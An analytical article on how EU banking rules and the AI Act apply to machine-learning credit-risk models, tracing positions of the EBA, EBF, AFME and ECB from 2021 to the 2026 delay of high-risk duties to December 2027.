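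The associations most often answered the problem of interpretability with tools that analyse a finished model. Shapley values, for example, divide a prediction among the facts that produced it. The French association's members used these and several graphical methods. The unsigned reply was more cautious. According to it, such tools can expose a faulty model but cannot fully explain a sound one, because the models are usually not causal. For instance, a Shapley value might show that an applicant's postcode added three points to the PD, but not that moving house would make the applicant less likely to default.

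In its 2023 report, the EBA gave figures for these methods: 40% for Shapley values, 28% for better reporting and documentation, 20% for graphical tools and 8% for sensitivity analysis. It described the 40% as a share of respondents, but 40% of the 14 respondents would be 5.6. The percentages fit a total of 25 mentions, so they are probably shares of mentions. They show which tools were popular among a small group of interested organisations. The EBA urged caution because the industry had little experience.

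Respondents used machine learning mainly to rank borrowers by probability of default (PD), and less often to set the PD of each grade, which requires a longer history of data. Only a few reported using it to value collateral, though supervisors in several countries suspected that more did.

### Retraining an approved model

Machine-learning models can update themselves as new data arrive, but a supervisor approves a particular version. The unsigned reply warned that banks could not use continuously updated models at all if every parameter update counted as a model change. AFME thought the rules made it unfeasible to update a model more often than every few years. It added that a challenger model that clearly outperforms the approved one should ideally replace it, but that the existing guidelines made this difficult.

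This mattered less for other banks. One French bank did not retrain its machine-learning models automatically, and savings banks updated theirs only when performance deteriorated.

In 2023, the EBA maintained its position that a bank must use the rules on model changes to assess any update to the system that calculates its capital. The bank needs approval if the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across grades changes significantly, and it may not split a large change into several small ones. However, a challenger model can keep learning from new data as long as the approved system stays the same.

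This seems a reasonable compromise. A model that retrained itself after several good years might lower its PDs, and therefore the bank's capital requirements, just before a recession. The drawback is that a bank may have to wait some time to use a model it knows is better.

The European Central Bank (ECB) has since reduced that delay. On 30 March 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would assess changes to credit-risk models after banks introduce them instead of before, subject to safeguards. It remains strict about machine-learning models. In the July 2025 revision of its guide to internal models, it asked that they be adequately explainable and perform well enough to justify their complexity. Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* confirms that the June 2026 version keeps these expectations.

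### One model for lending and capital

The EBA had also asked whether the proposed AI Act would cause difficulties for IRB models. The FBF declined to answer, calling the proposal both "very prescriptive and ambiguous". According to the unsigned reply, the Act would make machine learning in IRB models high-risk, which would discourage banks from adopting it. The ESBG was not very concerned, since other laws already contained most of the duties. It considered the requirements on explainability and fairness new but manageable.

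AFME wanted the Act to exclude IRB models explicitly. It argued that these models do not affect a lender's decisions about individuals, and that any credit score used as an input would already have to comply with the Act.

The use test, a banking rule in Article 144 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, poses a difficulty for this argument. It requires IRB ratings to play an essential role in a bank's risk management and credit approval. The rule is meant to stop a bank from showing its supervisor a model that produces low capital requirements while using another to make its real decisions. AFME's argument works for a credit score used only to calculate capital, but the use test requires the resulting rating to influence lending as well.

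In 2021 the EBA inferred from the use test that banks should take the AI Act's requirements into account for IRB models where relevant. By 2023 it wanted lawmakers to clarify that the high-risk entry covers only systems that assess people applying for credit, and does not apply directly to capital models. It still expected substantial indirect effects, because supervisors might read the use test as requiring a single rating for each borrower.

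Lawmakers largely provided this clarification in Recital 58 of the final Act, under which AI systems should not count as high-risk if banking law provides for their use in calculating capital requirements. However, the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, and a bank may use the same model for two purposes.

Suppose a bank's machine-learning model estimates that an applicant for a personal loan has a 2% probability of default. The bank uses that figure both to approve the loan and to calculate its capital. The approval is a creditworthiness assessment, so the model is high-risk despite Recital 58's exclusion for capital calculations. The bank must therefore apply the duties on data, documentation and human oversight to the whole model.

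The duties can then affect the bank's capital. If a test for bias leads the bank to remove a variable, the applicant's PD might rise from 2% to 3% and the expected loss from €80 to €120. If enough borrowers change grade, the bank needs its banking supervisor's approval to remove the variable.

Using separate models would not necessarily help. A bank could add a second model for lending, since the use test requires the IRB rating to have an essential role, not to decide every application alone. But if the IRB rating still helps decide whether a person gets a loan, it evaluates that person's creditworthiness. Recital 58 therefore seems to offer little protection to PD models for consumer loans. It is more useful for models that estimate only the loss after default. The high-risk entry covers only natural persons, so models for lending to companies are outside it anyway.

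How much extra work this means is less clear. In a preliminary comparison in 2023, the EBA found that most of the high-risk duties either matched the capital rules or could be met by following financial law. Some of the others were administrative, such as keeping technical documentation for ten years. The EBA expected the largest effect from duties to test for bias and ensure human oversight, which could change how a model performs.

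On bias, the EBA wanted lawmakers to confirm that a well-functioning model does not violate fundamental rights merely by treating people differently according to their credit risk. Lenders do have to distinguish between applicants, but a postcode can predict default accurately and still be a proxy for ethnic origin. The EBA acknowledged that capital rules are not designed to prevent discrimination. Its practical advice was better. It said that when a non-financial variable predicts default, the bank should find out why and check whether a financial variable would work as well.

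### The EBF's reply of May 2026

On 7 May 2026 the European Banking Federation (EBF) answered an EBA consultation on simplifying the rules for credit risk. Its 29-page *EBF Response to the EBA Discussion Paper on the simplification of credit risk framework* (2026) mentions machine learning once, to point out that the ECB's guide does not count regression as machine learning for its additional requirements. The EBF did not discuss how banks should explain or retrain more complex models, but it called the supervisory process for model changes "unduly burdensome" and wanted banks to have more freedom to value property with automated models.

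The AI Act section of the EBF's response concerns linear and logistic regression, which EBF members use extensively for both IRB models and credit scoring. The EBF reported that people disagreed about whether the use test automatically brings capital models within the Act. It asked the EBA to state in its publications that regression is outside the Act when a bank uses it in a fixed and fully transparent way. The EBF had made essentially the same argument about credit scores in 2024.

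If accepted, this would solve the problem of shared models for many banks, since regression is the most common technique in IRB models, but it would not help the savings banks that use gradient boosting. The EBF did not ask for lending and capital models to be separated. It even criticised a floor in the capital rules for making some estimates unsuitable for other purposes, which it thought undermined the use test.

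The EBA is an odd body to ask, because it has no power to decide what the AI Act covers. The European Banking Federation itself insisted elsewhere in the same reply, in a dispute over property valuation, that EBA guidelines cannot extend or override legislation. An EBA statement might reassure banks about how their supervisors read the Act, but it would not bind a court.

To support its position, the EBF also cited the *Opinion of the European Central Bank* (2026), adopted on 13 March. According to the consultancy iason, the ECB proposed clarifying that regression used in credit scoring should generally not be high-risk. This is narrower than the EBF's request, since a system can be AI without being high-risk. The practical difference for a bank would be fairly small, because most of the Act's burden comes from its duties for high-risk systems.

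## Overlap with banking supervision and the delay of the rules, 2021 to 2026

Even if logistic regression fell outside the AI Act, a bank that scores applicants with more complex machine learning would have to follow both the Act and banking law. The EBF has complained about this overlap since 2021. The final Act removed some of it, and in November 2025 the EBA found no significant contradictions between the two sets of rules. Lawmakers have since postponed the duties for credit scoring to December 2027 without removing the remaining overlap.

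### What the EBF meant by overlap

The European Banking Federation made three complaints in its September 2021 response, one of which was that the Act would duplicate other rules. It had already warned of duplication in 2020 and now applied the warning to creditworthiness assessment. It asked lawmakers to align the Act with the EBA's guidelines on loan origination and to separate it clearly from the new Consumer Credit Directive, which the Commission had proposed that June.

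The EBF also complained that authorities might judge the same kind of system differently. For example, one country's authority could accept a scoring model that another's would reject. The EBF wanted all authorities to use common criteria. It also wanted lawmakers to define the tasks of the new European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together national representatives, and to explain how existing authorities would fit in.

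The EBF also feared that banks and other lenders would be treated unequally, which is why it held to the principle of "same activity, same risks, same rules". Even if the same law binds a bank and an online retailer that offers credit, a financial supervisor might examine the bank's model closely while a general market authority barely looks at the retailer's.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. If lawmakers excuse banks from a duty because banking law already contains it, the retailer has to follow a rule that no longer applies to the bank. The EBF also welcomed the choice of financial supervisors as enforcers, which can spare a bank from dealing with an extra authority but makes it more likely that the bank and the retailer answer to different authorities. The EBF proposed common criteria, which would help only if the authorities applied them with similar effort.

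### What the final Act gives banks

The Act contains several special provisions for financial institutions that already have to follow governance rules under EU financial law. They vary a good deal in strength:

| Duty | Article | Treatment of banks |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | 17(4) | Counts as met through financial governance rules, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting |
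| Risk management | 9(10) | The bank may combine it with its existing procedures |
| Technical documentation and logs | 18(3), 19(2), 26(6) | The bank keeps them with the records that financial law requires |
| Monitoring by the deployer | 26(5) | Counts as met through financial governance rules |
| Monitoring by the provider after launch | 72(4) | The bank may use existing systems if they protect people equally well |
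| Reporting of serious incidents | 73(9) | Where equivalent reporting duties exist, the bank reports only breaches of fundamental rights |
| Data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | 10, 14, 15 | No special relief |

Articles 17(4) and 26(5) give banks the most relief, because a bank that follows its governance rules automatically meets the AI Act duty. Article 9(10) gives less relief, since it lets a bank put all its risk management into one procedure but still requires that procedure to cover everything in the Act, including risks to applicants' fundamental rights. The provisions on records mainly save a bank from keeping a second archive.

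The EBF deserves little credit for the relief on quality management and on monitoring by deployers, which was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, five months before the EBF's response. The proposal went further than the final Act in one respect, as it would have made the pre-launch check of a bank's credit-scoring system part of supervisors' regular review of the bank's risks and capital. Lawmakers dropped this, so a bank now carries out the check itself, separately from that review.

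The relief also affects competition between lenders. A lender not subject to comparable governance rules has to build the whole quality management system. On paper, the AI Act requires more of that lender than of a bank, which is the reverse of what the EBF feared. This seems fair, since the bank already pays to comply with the governance rules.

Lawmakers avoided one possible conflict with consumer credit law. Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in certain decisions about them, but only where other EU law does not already provide that right. The revised Consumer Credit Directive lets borrowers ask for an explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, so they would normally rely on the directive, and the lender would not have to explain the same refusal twice.

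### Which authority is in charge

Under Article 74(6), the national financial supervisor is normally the market surveillance authority for a bank's high-risk systems, but only those directly connected with a financial service. A bank's credit-scoring model falls under the financial supervisor, but its CV-sorting software may fall under another authority. Article 74(7) lets a country choose a different authority for financial services, as long as it ensures coordination.

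The ECB does not enforce the Act, even against the large banks it supervises. National authorities must tell the ECB about anything they find that may matter for its work. KPMG's *Setting the ground rules* (2024) pointed out that the ECB would continue to examine credit models for their effect on a bank's soundness. Several national and European bodies could therefore supervise the same model, and KPMG urged them to coordinate to avoid duplicate or contradictory requirements.

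In 2024, the trade publication Risk.net reported in *Europe’s new AI Act threatens supervisory ‘chaos’ for banks* that policy insiders expected a possible "turf war", because the Act would create new regulators solely for AI. One policymaker thought a new role for the Commission could conflict with the ECB's rules on model risk.

"Chaos" seems too strong a word for the supervision of credit scoring. The Commission mainly supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, while national authorities supervise the scoring systems. But a large bank still faces several authorities. The ECB may ask whether the bank's model predicts losses well, the AI Act authority may ask whether the bank has tested it for bias, and the data protection authority may ask whether the bank is allowed to use a particular fact about the applicant. A fourth authority may enforce the consumer credit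 rules.

If a bank uses a scoring system from a software company, the financial supervisor oversees the bank's use of it, but a different authority may oversee the company. The company also gets none of the relief for financial institutions. This case illustrates the EBF's worry about divided supervision better than a model that a bank builds and uses itself.

### The EBA's comparison in 2025

In November 2025, the EBA published the results of its mapping exercise, which compared the Act's duties for high-risk systems with the law for banks and payment firms, using assessments of people's creditworthiness as the main case. That law included capital rules, consumer and mortgage credit law, the EBA's own guidelines and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the security and reliability of financial firms' computer systems.

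The EBA found no significant contradictions between the Act and financial law. It described the Act as complementary, though it expected banks to need some effort to fit the two together. It also saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise existing ones.

This does not refute the complaint about duplication. Two laws contradict each other if a bank can't obey both, for instance because one requires it to delete data that the other requires it to keep. If they duplicate each other by requiring the same test, a bank can obey both but still waste money on the second set of paperwork.

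The EBA's letter to the Commission supports the EBF more directly. The EBA observed that banking law already covers much of what the Act requires on human oversight, data governance and cybersecurity, although the Act gives banks no relief from those requirements. These are substantial duties, so the EBF has a reasonable case for extending the relief to them. But because the overlap is only partial, the findings do not support the EBF's 2020 position that existing law made AI-specific legislation unnecessary.

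A comparison of legal texts also cannot show how well banks follow the rules. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the ECB found only a few examples of firms effectively applying data management standards and adapting them to AI models. This finding weakens the argument that existing data rules are sufficient, but it doesn't prove that a second set would work better, since banks might neglect those rules too. The ECB plans to follow up on data quality in its existing supervision.

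The exercise could not test the EBF's other complaints in the same way. It revealed little about unequal treatment because it covered banks and payment firms but not, for example, retailers that offer credit. It also could not show whether authorities in different countries would reach the same decisions, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply. But the EBA planned to support cooperation between financial supervisors and market surveillance authorities in 2026 and 2027, which suggests that it took the problem seriously.

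### Cybersecurity under both laws

How much of a duty is duplicated depends on the details. For example, a bank might train a credit-scoring model on past loans, including those of 1,000 borrowers with both a missed payment and high debt, of whom 182 defaulted. If the bank refused anyone with an estimated default risk above 10%, it would refuse similar applicants.

Suppose a dishonest employee changes 90 of those defaults to "repaid", which security specialists call data poisoning. The default rate in the records falls from 18.2% to 9.2%. When the bank retrains its model, it may start lending to people who are likely to default.

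DORA already requires the bank to guard against tampering with its data. The bank must protect the data's integrity, control who can change them, detect unusual activity, keep backups and test important systems. It must also report any major incident to its financial supervisor. Article 15 of the AI Act separately requires measures against data poisoning, where appropriate. The EBF is largely right about duplication here, because the same access controls and backups could satisfy both laws, although the bank would also have to describe them in the model's technical documentation and check them before launch.

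Other attacks need no access to the bank's records. A loan broker could submit hundreds of slightly different trial applications to learn which answers produce a good score, then coach clients to give those answers. Nobody has broken into a computer or altered a file, and the bank's systems are working normally. Article 15 covers inputs designed to make a model err, so the bank would have to consider whether its model is easy to manipulate. DORA applies less clearly to this weakness, though the bank's fraud controls may catch some of the applications.

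The simplest solution would be to treat banks that comply with DORA as meeting the general part of the cybersecurity duty, while keeping the requirements on attacks specific to AI. This would resemble the existing relief for quality management. For connected products, a high-risk AI system that meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act can already count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but there is no equivalent rule for banks that comply with DORA.

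### The simplification campaign

After the Act became law, the EBF made its case as part of a wider campaign to simplify banking regulation. The EBF's *Simply Competitive*, released on 18 July 2025, made recommendations in seven areas, from capital requirements to sustainability reporting, and covered the AI Act in less than a page.

On that page, the EBF repeated its request to exclude logistic regression when firms use it for financial purposes. It added the same request for expert systems, which follow rules written by people. It also reported that some national authorities, which it did not name, were interpreting the Commission's guidelines on regression differently. It had warned about this sort of divergence in 2021. A bank operating in two countries could have the same scorecard treated as AI in one and as ordinary software in the other.

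The EBF called for close coordination between financial authorities and the European AI Office, the Commission body that helps implement the Act. It also asked authorities to let the Act take effect before considering any more AI rules for finance. Four months later, the EBA concluded that new guidelines were not immediately necessary, which was consistent with this request.

On 19 January 2026 the EBF (2026) wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and three other commissioners. Its summary of the letter lists digital regulation and capital requirements among the priorities but does not name the AI Act. The EBF's April *Response to Targeted Consultation on the Competitiveness of the EU Banking Sector* (2026) discusses the Act at more length.

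The EBF's tone hardened between July 2025 and April 2026. In July 2025 it wrote that it did not advocate deregulation, but in April 2026 it called "simplification without deregulation" a myth to debunk and urged lawmakers to reform or undo unnecessary rules. It cited the AI Act as an example of premature intervention and argued that authorities should monitor innovation before imposing detailed rules. It also extended its old principle to "same activity, same risks, same rules, same supervision".

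In April, the EBF said that the GDPR and the Act overlap on automated decisions, transparency and explainability, and that differing interpretations create legal uncertainty. This is plausible, because both laws apply to a credit score and different authorities may enforce them. The EBF also asked the EU to avoid adding general requirements where a sector already has a comprehensive law, such as DORA. For cybersecurity, this would remove most of the duplicated work, but it could also remove the duty to consider the coached loan applicants.

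The EBF's argument about investment banking is weak. When the Commission asked why EU banks had lost market share to foreign competitors in this business, the EBF included the AI Act in its answer, saying it could slow the use of AI in EU banks while competitors elsewhere face fewer constraints. But the high-risk entry on creditworthiness covers only natural persons, and the clients of investment banks are mostly companies and governments. The duties for high-risk systems had also not started to apply, so they cannot explain a loss of market share that had already happened.

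The EBF has not argued for leaving AI unregulated. In May 2026 its deputy chief executive, Sébastien de Brouwer, warned that Europe's tighter oversight could raise banks' costs, but he also said that nobody in Europe was ready for a "wild west approach" without rules, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

### The delay to December 2027

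The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025, the technical standards for compliance were late, and some countries had not chosen their authorities. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law meant mainly to postpone these duties. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) traces the proposal to repeated complaints from industry and others about late standards and the resulting costs.

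The missing standards matter even to banks with long experience of model validation. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but gives no number for credit scoring. A bank that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without a standard, the bank has to defend its own interpretation to the authority.

The Commission wanted to link the new starting date to its confirmation that standards and other support were ready, with 2 December 2027 as the latest date for credit scoring. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. They reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026, after the talks almost collapsed in late April, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* (2026). The agreement delayed the rules for credit scoring by 16 months,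 to 2 December 2027.

It is not clear that the EBF asked for the delay to the AI Act. *Simply Competitive* did not request one, although it proposed that DORA-type legislation should take effect only once the detailed technical rules were available, and suggested postponing the Cyber Resilience Act as one option. In its April 2026 answers on digitalisation, the EBF supported the Commission's simplification initiatives but named no date for the AI Act.

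Other banking groups were more explicit. AFME welcomed the proposed delay in November 2025, saying it would give firms time to understand the rules and fit them into existing risk controls. In January, AFME again supported considering a delay but had concerns about the Commission's design. *EU Digital Package* (Martovoy, Laurent and Miroshnichenko, 2026) sets out the position of Luxembourg's ABBL, which wanted to postpone the duties for credit scoring even longer, until August 2028.

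Banks generally welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy (2026) in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*. But from August 2026, banks still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

On 9 July 2025, before the Commission had proposed a delay, 43 associations, including the consumer group BEUC and the digital rights network EDRi, urged it not to postpone or reopen the Act. Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify* reported their concern about growing pressure to "stop the clock".

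For credit scoring, the strongest objection to the delay is that it lets more systems qualify for the exemption for those already in use. Under the original timetable, a machine-learning model that a bank launches in March 2027 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from its first day. Under the new one, the model will already be in use when the requirements begin, so it can remain exempt until the bank significantly changes its design. Some applicants could therefore wait much longer than 16 months for the Act's protections. Banking law, consumer credit law and the GDPR still protect them in the meantime, so the delay is less serious than it would be in an unregulated industry.

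The standards argument still justifies some delay, since it makes little sense to penalise a bank for failing to follow guidance that does not exist. But lawmakers could have postponed the duties without exempting the models that banks launch during the extra 16 months, by giving those models a later deadline.

Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* confirms that the EU has adopted the amendment. On 5 August 2026, three days after the original deadline, Payment Expert (2026) also gave December 2027 as the new deadline for financial firms. Banks have more time to prepare, but their duties are largely the same. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) advised businesses to treat the changes mainly as an extension, not as a material relaxation of the duties.

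The EBF may have a better chance of reducing the overlap through the Digital Fitness Check, a wider Commission review of how the EU's digital laws work together. The EBF gave the review an assessment of 11 laws, identifying overlaps and areas to simplify. The first round of feedback closed on 11 March 2026 with just under 200 submissions. At that point, the review's scope and what the Commission would propose afterwards were still unclear, according to IAPP (2026).
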